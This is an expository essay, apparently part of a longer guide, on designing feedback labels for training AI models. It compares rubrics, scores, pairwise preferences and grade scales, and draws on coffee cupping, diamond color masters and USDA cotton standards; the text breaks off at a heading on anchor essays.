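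The main complaint was that the form mixed questions about how a coffee tastes with questions about whether that taste is pleasant. People can use reference samples to learn to rate acidity consistently, but whether they find it pleasant depends on the person. When the association surveyed more than 1,500 users, they split about evenly on whether the form was mainly subjective or mainly objective. In a study from 2021 and 2022, cuppers described coffees reliably, but their preferences fell into two distinct groups. Under the old system, a cupper in the smaller group could look like a poor taster just for having different preferences.

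The Coffee Value Assessment, which the association introduced in 2023, therefore separates describing a coffee from judging it. On the descriptive form, cuppers rate the intensity of acidity, sweetness and other properties on a 15-point scale and tick flavors on a list, with no total score. On the affective form, they rate their impression of quality from 1 to 9 in eight categories, using either their own preference or that of a market they know. Coffee Magazine's *Introducing the Coffee Value Assessment by the SCA* gives the example of cuppers who all agree that a coffee is floral, though one finds it refreshing and another finds it soapy. Two other forms cover the physical condition of the beans and facts such as origin and certification. Cuppers should not see those facts until they have finished tasting, because knowing where a coffee comes from changes how people perceive it.

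A score out of 100 survives, but it comes only from the affective form. Straight 5s give 79 and straight 9s give 100, which implies the formula

score = 52.75 + 0.65625 × (sum of the eight marks) − 2u − 4d

where u is the number of cups that taste different from the rest and d is the number of defective cups. A single moldy cup usually counts as both, so it costs six points, about as much as lowering the eight marks by nine points in all. The association left the formula off the form, partly to make reverse cupping harder.

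In April 2025, the Specialty Coffee Association announced that it would take over the Q Grader certificate, the trade's best-known qualification, from the Coffee Quality Institute and base it on the new system starting October 1. This made the change hard for professionals to avoid. Daily Coffee News' *SCA Officially Launches Q Grader Courses Tied to the CVA* (2025) reported on the day of the launch that everyday use of the new system had generally spread slowly.

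Many working graders were upset. In Fresh Cup's *The SCA's Q Program Takeover Leaves the Coffee Industry Divided*, Nico Herr, who helps run an exporter in Uganda, said the change had taken away a common language. Ruth Ann Church, a Q Grader and importer, compared the result to the Tower of Babel. Instructors who made a living from the old course worried about their careers. Nadja Schwarz, a certified Q Grader, writes in *"Evolved Q" and the new Coffee Value Assessment* that the new total has nothing in common with the old one. Kornman also finds the new scoring confusing, but he thinks the reform exposes how subjective the old standards were, though they were often promoted as universal.

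The loss of a common language is a serious objection, because a score in a contract is useful only if both sides understand it the same way. But the old scores may have been less of a common language than they seemed. *Cross-Cultural Comparison of the Espresso Protocol Repeatability* cites research that found no correlation between importers' and exporters' cupping scores. Some evidence also suggests that the new score is less unfamiliar than its critics fear. In a trial that the association describes in *The Coffee Value Assessment (CVA) In Action*, experienced cuppers were surprised by how closely their affective scores matched their scores on the form used by the Cup of Excellence, a leading competition. This evidence is limited to the association's own account of one group.

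The commercial value of the descriptive form is still unproven. If buyers are to choose coffees by their attributes, sellers need to know which attributes each market rewards. Kim Elena Ionescu of the association told producing countries in October 2025 that the association still had limited data on this, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Report of the 4th meeting of the Focus Group on Specialty Coffee* (2026).

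### The halo effect

Splitting a grade into parts helps only if raters judge each part separately, and often they don't. In the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike named in 1920, one striking quality influences the scores for all the others. An annotator impressed by an answer's clear, confident prose may give it a high mark for accuracy without checking the facts.

Fernández-Alduenda and colleagues report that a coffee cupper's mark for flavor alone predicts the other marks and the total reasonably well. They even allow experienced cuppers who have tasted the coffee thoroughly to give a "hunch" total instead of adding up the marks. This looks like a strong halo effect, but the correlations don't prove it, because careful farming and processing may improve a coffee's flavor, aftertaste and mouthfeel all at once.

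A researcher with two raters can check whether a correlation between accuracy and tone marks comes from the answers themselves or from each rater's general impression of them. Suppose both raters score the same 100 answers for accuracy and tone. The researcher calculates the correlation between one rater's accuracy and tone marks, then the correlation between that rater's accuracy marks and the other rater's tone marks. If accurate answers do tend to have a better tone, both correlations will be high. They should also be about equal if the raters are equally precise and their errors on the two qualities are independent. A correlation of 0.8 within a rater and only 0.4 across raters would suggest that each rater's general impression is affecting both marks.

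A more direct test for a halo effect is to change one quality and hold the other fixed. This is difficult with coffee but easy with text. A researcher can rewrite an answer in a warmer tone, keep every fact, and give the two versions to different annotators. If the warmer version gets higher marks for accuracy, its tone has influenced the accuracy scores.

*CMI-RewardBench (2026)* shows why ordinary correlations are hard to interpret. People compared pieces of AI-generated music and voted separately on which sounded better and which followed the instructions better. The same piece won both votes in 82% of 4,027 cases, compared with 91% in the project's machine-made labels. The AI labeler may have shown a stronger halo effect than people did, or the two sets of music may have differed. A single overall vote would have hidden the 18% of human judgments in which one piece sounded better and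 the other followed the instructions better.

A halo also undermines one of the main reasons for collecting several marks, which is that averaging cancels errors. If a cupper's good mood or a pleasant first sip raises all eight marks, their average is no more reliable than one of them. Developers can reduce the problem by assigning different qualities to different annotators, or by having each annotator score one quality across a whole batch before starting the next. *DR Tulu (2025)*, a project that trains AI models to do research, gives its AI judge one criterion at a time and tells it to ignore the answer's other qualities. The order of the questions may matter too, because an annotator who has already declared a winner may choose the remaining marks to justify it. Coffee cuppers give their overall mark last.

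### Separate labels for AI answers

Accuracy, completeness, tone and safety are different kinds of quality, so one question probably can't measure them all well. An expert can usually check accuracy by looking up the right answer. Completeness depends on what the user needed to know. Tone is largely a matter of taste, and a safety failure may make an otherwise excellent answer unusable. A developer who collects separate ratings for each quality can have specialists grade accuracy and a broad sample of users grade tone.

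Rubrics divide the judgment further, into yes-or-no questions that often apply to only one prompt, such as whether an answer about a tax return gives the correct deadline. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* points out that these verdicts, unlike preference labels, let a developer see which criterion the judge got wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people agree more on narrow questions. In *JudgeProfile (2026)*, seven people judged 23 pairs of answers, first overall and then on two or three specific attributes. This is close to the coffee reform's split between judging and describing. Agreement ranged from 40% to 100% across pairs on the overall preference, and from 58% to 100% on the attributes. The raters also left fewer of the attribute questions unresolved. But the researchers chose 21 of the pairs because AI judges had disagreed about which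 answer was better, so the study does not show how large the gain would be on ordinary pairs. The overall question also came first, so it may have influenced the attribute answers.

Overall judgments outperformed rubric scores in the largest direct test of the two methods. *JudgmentBench* recruited 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers scored each answer against an expert-written rubric for some tasks and picked the better of two answers for others. Their picks favored the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and their rubric scores favored it 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A comparison typically took 1.9 minutes, and scoring an answer with a rubric typically took 4.7.

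The rubrics did badly mainly because they rarely separated better answers from worse ones. When the researchers compared answers of different quality on each criterion, the answers earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. The answers differed in things like depth, nuance and willingness to take a position, which are hard to put in a checklist but which the lawyers could notice when they compared whole answers.

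Two features of the experiment weaken the case against rubrics. First, the better answers were usually longer, and lawyers may have favored length. The researchers had lawyers judge pairs in which the lower-quality answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would leave a success rate of roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%, although nobody adjusted the rubric figure in the same way. Second, the lawyers who used rubrics not only itemized their judgments but also scored each answer on its own, so itemizing may not explain the whole gap.

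Rubrics have done better in training experiments. *Rubrics as Rewards (2025)* compared rubric rewards with a simpler method, in which an AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer. According to *JudgmentBench*, the models trained with rubrics did better than both versions in medicine and science. Reference answers in those fields are unusually clear-cut, which makes it easier to list in advance what a good answer should contain.

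*Autorubric (2026)* tested rubric rewards on instructions with several requirements, using about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. After training, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The answers were also a third shorter, so the improvement did not come from padding. The average score during training rose for three passes through the data and then fell. A check with a different AI judge also showed an improvement but was inconclusive, so some of the improvement may be specific to the judge that supplied the rewards.

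These experiments support using rubrics when experts can say beforehand what a good answer must contain. For work like legal analysis, it seems safer to collect an overall preference as well, and to treat frequent conflicts between that preference and the rubric score as a sign that the rubric is missing something.

### What fixed weights lose

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number for each answer, so developers who split a judgment generally have to put it back together. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes a common method. Each criterion has a fixed weight, which is negative for faults, and the reward is

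(weights of good points present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring signs)

An invented rubric for a question about a painkiller shows what can go wrong:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 4 | yes | yes |
| Lists common side effects | 3 | yes | no |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | yes | no |
| Uses plain language | 1 | yes | no |
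| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | −5 | yes | no |
| **Reward from the weighted sum** | | **0.67** | **0.60** |

Answer X could seriously harm someone, yet it gets the higher reward because its positive points outweigh its one terrible fault. A larger penalty would fix this example, but enough positive points could outweigh that too. *V-Rubrics (2026)*, which trains models that answer questions about images, instead uses a veto, in which one confirmed fault of a specified kind cancels the credit for everything else. Under that rule, X would get nothing from the rubric, and Y would get 0.40 for meeting four of the ten positive points. However, a judge who wrongly reports a fault also cancels the whole reward, so a veto suits faults that judges can identify reliably.

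A sum also gives the same reward to quite different answers. With the weights above, an answer whose only failing is omitting the dose gets 0.73. So does one that gives the dose but omits the side effects and uses jargon. Because their rewards are equal, training doesn't favor either one.

A criterion's weight doesn't show how much it affects the ranking. Uniformity, cleanness and sweetness made up 30% of the old coffee score, but nearly every good coffee got full marks for them, so they barely separated one good coffee from another. Similarly, a rubric criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every reward. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) addresses this with a method from educational testing. It treats each criterion like an exam question and estimates how well it distinguishes better answers from worse ones. A small model trained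 this way scored 1.7 points higher across four datasets than one trained with a standard method. A version that judged only half the criteria came within 0.1 points of the standard method with all of them.

That is a modest gain, and the approach would need care with safety, because a criterion that almost every answer meets may reveal little about general quality but still matter enormously when an answer fails it. The developer has to decide how heavily to penalize such a failure, since this can't be determined by statistical analysis of the labels.

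The right weights also vary with the task. Tone matters more in a letter of condolence than in a tax calculation, and a developer may later change its mind about the weights for either. A developer that has kept the separate labels, rather than only the totals, can quickly recalculate the rewards with new weights without paying people to judge the answers again.

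## Choosing between scores and comparisons, and how many grades to use

Once a developer has settled on its criteria, it has to decide how annotators will record their judgments. They can score each answer, pick the better of two, or rank several. Each format captures only part of what the annotator noticed, and each is prone to its own mistakes.

### Scoring one answer at a time

A score is a single number, such as a grade from 1 to 5, that the developer can compare with the scores of other answers, including answers to different questions. Scores therefore suit jobs like discarding every answer graded below 3.

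Raters differ in severity and cutoffs, and they can also score inconsistently because they forget how they used the scale before. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers rate words and short phrases on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and showed them 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. Workers gave a repeated term a different score 37% of the time, and they were less consistent after longer gaps.

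A score also hides any difference smaller than one grade. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two answers on a five-point scale and then stated a preference between them. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer.

### Choosing between two answers

A preference label in its basic form records only which answer won. Its great advantage is that the rater's severity cancels out. Suppose a rater's leniency adds an amount b to everything they judge (b is negative for a severe rater). The difference they perceive between the two answers is

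(qA + b + eA) − (qB + b + eB) = (qA − qB) + (eA − eB)

and b has disappeared. Take two answers worth 6 and 5 points, and a severe rater who marks everything two points too low. That rater sees a 4 and a 3 and correctly picks the first answer. With separate scores, the severe rater might mark only the better answer and give it a 4, while a neutral colleague gives the other a 5, so the scores put them in the wrong order.

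Subtracting one answer's score from the other's cancels a rater's bias only if the same person judges both answers and the bias affects both equally. If a rater gives an extra point for length, the longer answer gets it, and subtraction does not remove that point.

The same subtraction removes the absolute level of quality. Answers worth 1 and 2 points produce the same label as answers worth 8 and 9, so a reward model trained only on comparisons can identify the best of ten bad answers without indicating that all ten are bad. NVIDIA gave its annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference an extra option, "neither response is valid", but left those judgments out of the training data.

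A few coarse scores can restore the missing level. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a reward model that predicts two things about each answer: its average reward r, and the spread s in how people value it. Comparisons alone can't determine either. As in the Bradley-Terry formula, only gaps in r matter, and here even the size of the gaps is undetermined, because multiplying every r and s by the same positive number changes none of the predicted preferences. But two yes-or-no questions about each answer are enough to determine both: is it above a low bar τ1, and is it above a high bar τ2? If z1 and z2 are the points on the standard normal curve that match the two shares of "yes" answers, then

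s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s × z1

For example, suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people place an answer above the low bar and 50% above the high one. Then z1 is about 1 and z2 is 0, so s and r are both about 1. Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four datasets. They derived their yes-or-no labels from existing scores, some of them from AI models, so how consistently annotators would answer the two questions themselves is still unknown.

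### Errors that comparisons keep

Raters may favor an answer because of where it appears. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. The second answer also got the higher helpfulness score more often, so it may have been better, or reading it last may have influenced both judgments. A developer can tell these explanations apart by showing half of the annotators the same pairs in the opposite order.

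Putting answers side by side may also draw attention to differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had AI judges evaluate pairs of chatbot answers, then rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the judges' comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by their scores. In another test, the judges had to assess only whether the answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. The judges gave the two answers identical scores in 85 to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons.

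Those judges were all AI models, and people may behave differently. Still, the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have favored longer answers when they compared them, so the risk probably applies to people too. Some of the scores' resistance to irrelevant differences may also come from low sensitivity, since a judge that gives most answers the same score will miss small real differences as well.

### Strength of preference and ties

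The most common way to collect preferences, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is a graded comparison, in which the rater chooses an answer and indicates how much better it is. NVIDIA's annotators could call it "slightly better", "better" or "much better". These grades recover some information about the size of the gap, but they bring back a version of the scale problem, because raters differ on where "better" ends and "much better" begins. Before any filtering, agreement among NVIDIA's annotators on these labels was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489.

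Recording how strongly raters prefer one answer can improve a reward model, depending on how the training uses that information. NVIDIA tested its reward models on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two answers. A model trained without preference strength scored 91.5, and one trained with more weight on strong preferences scored 92.7. A third, trained to make the reward gap between answers at least as large as the stated strength, also scored 91.5.

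*ResponseRank* (2025) shows why such gains need a control. A model trained on random strength labels beat the standard model on one test, probably because the standard model had trained for too long. The random labels did not help on RewardBench. In the same experiments, response time, which can be recorded without asking annotators for anything extra, worked poorly as a measure of how easy a choice was, perhaps because the annotators also had to explain their choices.

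A tie option lets raters record that they see no real difference, but it also lets them avoid a hard decision. NVIDIA left it out to make annotators look more closely. If two answers really are equal, a forced choice is close to random. Over many labels, each answer wins about 50% of the time, but a single label looks the same as a real preference. NVIDIA collected several labels per pair and dropped the 22% of pairs whose labels averaged zero because annotators had disagreed.

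Developers who allow ties need a way to model them, since the basic Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes. They can count a tie as half a win for each answer or use Davidson's extension of the formula, which gives ties their own probability. "Equally good" and "both unacceptable" should be separate options, because the first is a comparison between the answers and the second is a judgment of their absolute quality.

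### Rankings and best-worst choices

A rater can also put a whole set of answers in order. Ranking k answers yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. A ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than the next. The comparisons aren't independent either, because a rater who misreads the best answer and puts it last gets every comparison involving it wrong. Long rankings are tiring, and a rater may care much less about sixth and seventh place than about first.

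Best-worst choice avoids most of the sorting. The rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, this settles five of the six possible comparisons, all except the one between the two middle items. Each item appears in several different sets, and its score is the percentage of times raters chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

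Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst choices with scores on a nine-point scale for 3,207 terms, using the same total number of annotations for each method. They repeatedly split the annotations in half and checked how closely the two halves ranked the terms. The rank correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for scores, and the best-worst method reached 0.95 with only 30% as many annotations. The gap was much wider for awkward items. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for scores.

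The format would probably help less with AI answers. The experiment equalized the number of annotations but not the time they took, and reading four long answers may take half an hour, while reading four short phrases takes a few seconds. The format looks most useful for short answers, or for answers that annotators have to read anyway.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both formats for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. Thirteen crowd workers scored the answers individually from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs. The researchers converted the scores into preferences and reported that the two formats disagreed in 58% of human comparisons. (Their table of results implies 59.4%.)

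The 58% figure is less alarming than it looks. The two formats favored different answers in only 14.2% of the pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The 58% also includes ordinary disagreement between annotators, because different people did the scoring and the comparing. To measure that disagreement, the researchers checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the two formats agreed about 63% of the time (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45%). Changing the format thus produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. The format probably still had some effect, since two panels of three should agree more often than a panel and a single person.

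Bansal and colleagues also found that the evaluation format affected which reward model looked better. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, with both kinds of feedback coming from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each model to select the best of 64 answers. People then judged the selected answers against those of a reference model. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When they scored answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. The reward model trained on the matching format did better in each evaluation, but with 553 test questions, the 0.7-point difference under scoring could easily be chance.

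Later studies suggest that the two formats conflict less when the same people use both. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. The true figure may be lower, because annotators who had just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 were unlikely to prefer the second. The best reward models trained on each format did almost equally well on RewardBench, at 93.0 for scores and 92.7 for comparisons. Training first on scores and then on comparisons gave 93.7, so each format seems to have contributed something the other lacked.

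*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* shows more clearly what comparisons and scores each contribute. The same experts scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. Their rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons (a Kendall's W of 0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on scores (0.697). The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as scores, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalized the numbers. Scores were still needed to fix the scale. The researchers used two methods to turn comparisons into five-point scores, and the two sets of results differed by an average of 0.16 points when they tied the scale to paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, and by 0.28 when they did not.

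Neither study repeated the 2023 evaluation test, so a developer should still be wary of evaluating a model only in the feedback format used to train it. When an AI model does the labeling, scores may even be better than comparisons for training. *AIR* (2025) got its best results by having a model score each answer separately.

Cost is another reason to use both scores and comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that scores can be cheaper than comparisons but are inefficient at separating items of similar quality. A developer could use quick scores to eliminate the weak answers, then use comparisons to separate those that are close in quality.

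### How many grades to use

Coin graders use the finest scale of any grading trade. William Sheldon published the 70-point scale in 1949 for early American large cents, with only three grades (60, 65 and 70) for mint-state coins, those that had never circulated. Graders now use all eleven whole numbers from 60 to 70 for mint-state coins. Neighboring grades have very similar definitions. A 64 may have several small contact marks in groups and one or two moderately heavy ones, while a 65 may have a few small scattered marks or two larger ones. A coin graded 65 may receive a 64 or a 66 when it is resubmitted.

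Below 60 the steps are much wider, for example from 20 to 25 to 30. Because the steps are unequal, the numbers give only the order of the grades, and averaging them would be misleading. The grades are closest together at the top because small differences there can be worth a lot of money.

The useful fineness of a scale depends on the graders' error. Jin and colleagues estimated that, for cards, the whole-number grade PSA 9 and the half-point grade BGS 8.5 each spanned about 2.6 times the firm's typical error, so the more precise firm had the narrower grade.

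An invented example shows what happens as grades become narrower than the error. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, raters share the same cutoffs, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. Recording a grade instead of the exact impression adds a rounding error, so the total error of one recorded grade is √(5² + width²/12). Away from the ends of the scale, the results are:

| Grades on the scale | Width of each grade | Two raters give the same grade | Total error of one grade |
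|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 72% | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 49% | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 5 points | 27% | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 6% | 5.0 points |

Going from five grades to ten removes about a quarter of the error, but going from 20 to 100 removes less than 4%, while exact agreement between raters falls from 27% to 6%. The lower agreement does no harm by itself, because the raters' impressions haven't changed. But somebody has to define 99 boundaries instead of 19, and anyone who acts on a one-grade difference is mostly acting on noise. Adding raters is a better use of effort. If four raters use the ten-grade scale and their errors are independent, their average has an error of only about 2.9 points.

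Recent evidence does not identify one best scale length for AI labels. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six AI models to score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human and average AI scores was highest on the 0–5 scale (an intraclass correlation of 0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). The human panel was very reliable on all three scales (0.941 to 0.957). From these figures, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an estimated reliability for a single student of about 0.65 on the 0–5 scale, 0.57 on 0–10 and 0.63 on 0–100.

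The 0–100 scale did not come last, which it should have if fewer grades were simply better. More importantly, the raters could enter fractions, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers and not the number of grades. The best range also varied with the material, and on MT-Bench it was 0–10. A developer would do better to try two or three scales on its own task and have the same people score some items twice on each.

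### Several labels for one pair

When several annotators judge the same pair, the developer can record either the majority choice or the share who preferred each answer. If seven out of ten annotators prefer A, the share gives a probability label of 0.7, from which the reward model learns that the choice is contested. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full distribution of labels, because persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the item. A majority label discards this information, and two annotators who disagree produce no majority. In the data for *Whose Gold?* (2026), two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule would have decided about half of the labels.

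Estimating a probability for each pair is expensive. If 70% of all potential annotators prefer A, the share in a sample of ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and the share in a sample of three by about 26. Fortunately, a model can learn probabilities from single labels by pooling what it learns from many pairs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained an AI judge to state a probability p that answer B is better, and rewarded it with

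1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of annotators choose B. A judge that always states 1 earns 0.70 on average, and one that states 0.7 earns 0.79, which is the highest average available. The judge therefore does best by stating the true share, even though it never sees more than one label per pair.

The researchers trained one judge on 50,000 pairs with one label each and another on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The judge trained on single labels matched the majority view on test pairs 87% of the time, compared with 83% for the judge trained on how the ten labels were split. But they used reinforcement learning for the first judge and ordinary supervised training for the second, which may account for some of the difference. The labels also came from an AI model that took on different personas, not from people.

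Human data support the same conclusion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used people's labels of emotions in conversations and found that a second extra label on an item improved predictions less than the first. In all 15 budget settings it tested, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14. One label on each of many pairs is therefore a reasonable default for training data. Test sets need several labels per pair, because the developer needs to know how contested each pair is.

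A single comparison from each person also can't show how strongly people hold their preferences, however many take part. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer detailed ones. Their choices show a 60–40 split, but not that switching to short answers would hurt the minority more than it would help the majority. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that average benefit across a population cannot be recovered when each user makes only one comparison. To estimate that average, the developer needs several comparisons from the same people and a record of who made each one.

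## Reference examples that fix the meaning of each grade

An answer's score depends partly on how strict the rater is. Comparing two answers removes that effect but can't show whether both are bad. Graders in several trades avoid both problems by comparing each new item with a specimen whose grade they already know. For example, a diamond with more color than the best possible G but less than the best possible H is a G, and a strict grader and a lenient one should both be able to see that.

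### Why written descriptions leave cutoffs loose

Suppose a guideline defines a 4 out of 5 as "accurate, with only minor omissions", and an answer about renewing a passport leaves out the fee. One annotator considers this minor and gives a 4. Another thinks people need to know the fee before they apply, and gives a 3. Both have followed the guideline. The developer could define "minor" more precisely, but annotators would then have to interpret the new wording. If the guideline instead includes this answer, graded 3, with a sentence explaining why, annotators know how to grade it and can use it to judge similar omissions.

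Diamond dealers once graded color mostly with words, calling the most colorless stones "River" or "Water" and pale yellow ones "Cape" (King, Geurts and colleagues, 2008, *Color Grading “D-to-Z” Diamonds at the GIA Laboratory*). Sellers abused the term "blue white" so much that the US Federal Trade Commission banned its misuse. Many jewelers also kept a few diamonds for comparison, but their sets differed, so two jewelers could easily give the same stone different grades. A private specimen helps one rater stay consistent over time, but raters who want to agree with each other need to share specimens or match their own to a common set.

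If raters share a reference example that sits exactly on the cutoff between two grades, comparing an item with it shows which side of the cutoff the item is on. The comparison also cancels the rater's leniency, which affects both judgments equally. The rater may still misperceive the example, but can reduce that error by studying it again, whereas rereading an answer doesn't make a severe rater less severe.

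Psychologists call these specimens anchors, and they use the same word for a well-known bias. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Reference examples, unlike the number on the wheel, are relevant to the judgment being made. But annotators can still be biased by seeing a colleague's score for the answer they are about to grade. A developer should therefore show the grades of the reference examples and hide any earlier score for the new answer.

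### Diamond master stones

The Gemological Institute of America has graded master stones for jewelers since 1941. The differences between neighboring masters are tiny, and untrained observers often see none between the E, F and G stones. Yet in December 2008, price lists showed a gap of about 32% between a D and an E for a one-carat, internally flawless round diamond.

The Institute tries to make the masters alike in everything except color. It accepts only round, well-proportioned diamonds of at least a quarter of a carat, with no flaws visible to the naked eye and no brown or gray cast. Stones in one set should differ in weight by no more than a tenth of a carat. Masters from E to J must show no fluorescence, because a yellowish stone that glows blue under ultraviolet light can look less yellow than it is.

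Each master marks the top edge of its grade, the end with the least color. A stone that matches the G master is a G, and one with slightly less color is an F. Any stone with less color than the E master is a D, so the set needs no D master. Because the masters mark the edges of grades, the grader only has to judge whether a stone has more color than the master. If the masters came from the middle of each grade, the grader would have to estimate the halfway point between two masters.

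Even skilled graders can place a stone only to within slightly less than a fifth of a grade, so the Institute accepts a master stone within that distance of its own. As a result, a diamond that serves as a jeweler's L master may receive a K on an ordinary grading report.

The Institute's staff grade diamonds in a viewing box with fluorescent lamps that imitate daylight, fixed 8 to 10 inches above the stones. Ten master stones, graded E to N, sit in a white tray. The grader lays the diamond face down to reduce reflections and moves it along the row from the colorless end until it is a grade or two too far. The grader then moves it back until it falls between two neighboring masters, which most observers find easier than matching a color exactly. All the masters stay in view because people remember subtle color differences poorly. Each grade is based on at least two or three independent assessments,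 and since 2001 one of these has come from a measuring instrument for most stones.

Side-by-side comparison can also create illusions. When two diamonds are nearly identical, swapping their positions can change which one looks darker, so graders compare such a diamond with the master from both sides. In the late 1990s, the Institute also placed two identical color chips in a row that ran from pale to yellow, and graders saw them as different because of the chips around them. The Institute later moved to a longer tray that keeps the masters farther apart. Annotators may similarly overrate a mediocre answer when they see it beside a terrible reference answer. Showing one reference from each side of the cutoff should reduce this effect.

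Specimens also need maintenance. The Institute boils its masters in sulfuric acid every two to four weeks. Some customers returned sets that had gone without this cleaning for so long that stones with rough edges looked up to four grades different.

A master set works only for the kind of stone it contains. When more brown diamonds reached the market after the mid-1980s, graders who compared them with yellow masters tended to look only for yellow and graded the stones too high, so the Institute made a separate brown set. King and colleagues, most of whom worked for the Institute, say that the vast majority of diamonds first graded in the 1970s get the same grade when owners resubmit them. Owners choose which stones to resubmit, so this consistency may not hold for the rest.

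### Boxes of cotton

In the American cotton trade, physical samples legally define many color grades. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Official Cotton Standards of the United States for Length of Staple* and the color standards printed after it define "Middling Color" as any color within the range of a set of samples that the USDA keeps in a container marked as the original standard, effective July 1, 1987. Fifteen color grades of upland cotton, the main American type, have physical samples. Ten more have only descriptions, most of which place the grade between two others. For example, Middling Light Spotted is cotton whose color falls between Middling and Middling Spotted.

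Classers around the world can't all use the same box of samples, so the department makes working copies. According to an undated USDA presentation, it makes about 3,000 upland boxes a year, with cotton from up to six bales for each standard. Each color box shows the bottom of its grade, the opposite edge from a diamond master, and each leaf sample shows the most leaf that the grade allows. Either edge works as long as everybody knows which one the sample shows. For fiber length, the regulations call for specimens from the middle of each range, which makes sense because the edges are already defined in inches.

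The boxes expire every June 30, because cotton changes color and repeated use wears out the samples. Industry delegates must approve new boxes before they go out. For Pima, a long-fibered type, delegates first approve six guide boxes and then match all the others to them, according to the California ginners' and growers' association (CCGGA, *2026 American Pima Grade Standards Guide Box Review and Standards Matching*, 2026). *Universal Cotton Standards Matching Meeting* (2023) reports that delegates approved 1,500 boxes at the upland meeting in June 2023 and that a photographer then recorded each one. Delegates don't always accept the boxes as the department offers them. The Bremen Cotton Exchange (2022) reported that two low-grade standards received some extra fine leaf during that year's approval process.

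An advisory committee votes on proposed changes to the standards. According to the program for USDA's *30th Universal Cotton Standards Conference* (2024), American growers and ginners have 12 votes, while American merchants, American textile manufacturers, foreign merchants and foreign spinners have six each. A recommendation needs a three-fourths majority. Growers would gain from a looser standard and mills from a stricter one, but neither side has enough votes to pass a recommendation alone.

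The department checks new guide boxes against the originals from 1986, not just against last year's boxes. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of copying introduces a random error of a tenth of a grade. Boxes copied directly from the originals would always be off by about a tenth of a grade. If each year's boxes were instead copied from the previous year's, the errors would grow with the square root of the number of copies, and after 38 years they would typically reach 0.1 × √38, or about 0.6 of a grade. Nobody would notice, because each box would closely resemble the one before it.

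But the originals are also cotton, and they age. USDA's *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Universal Cotton Standards* (2024) announced a proposal to "refresh" the 1986 set, along with a proposed standard for color grades measured by instrument. The June 2024 conference agenda included selecting replacements. The committee had recently returned from a ten-year break (USDA, 2024). In July 2026, the regulations still defined the grades by the containers marked 1987.

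Coin graders have a specimen set that lasts much longer, but owning one has not spared them complaints of grade inflation.

### Anchor papers for essays

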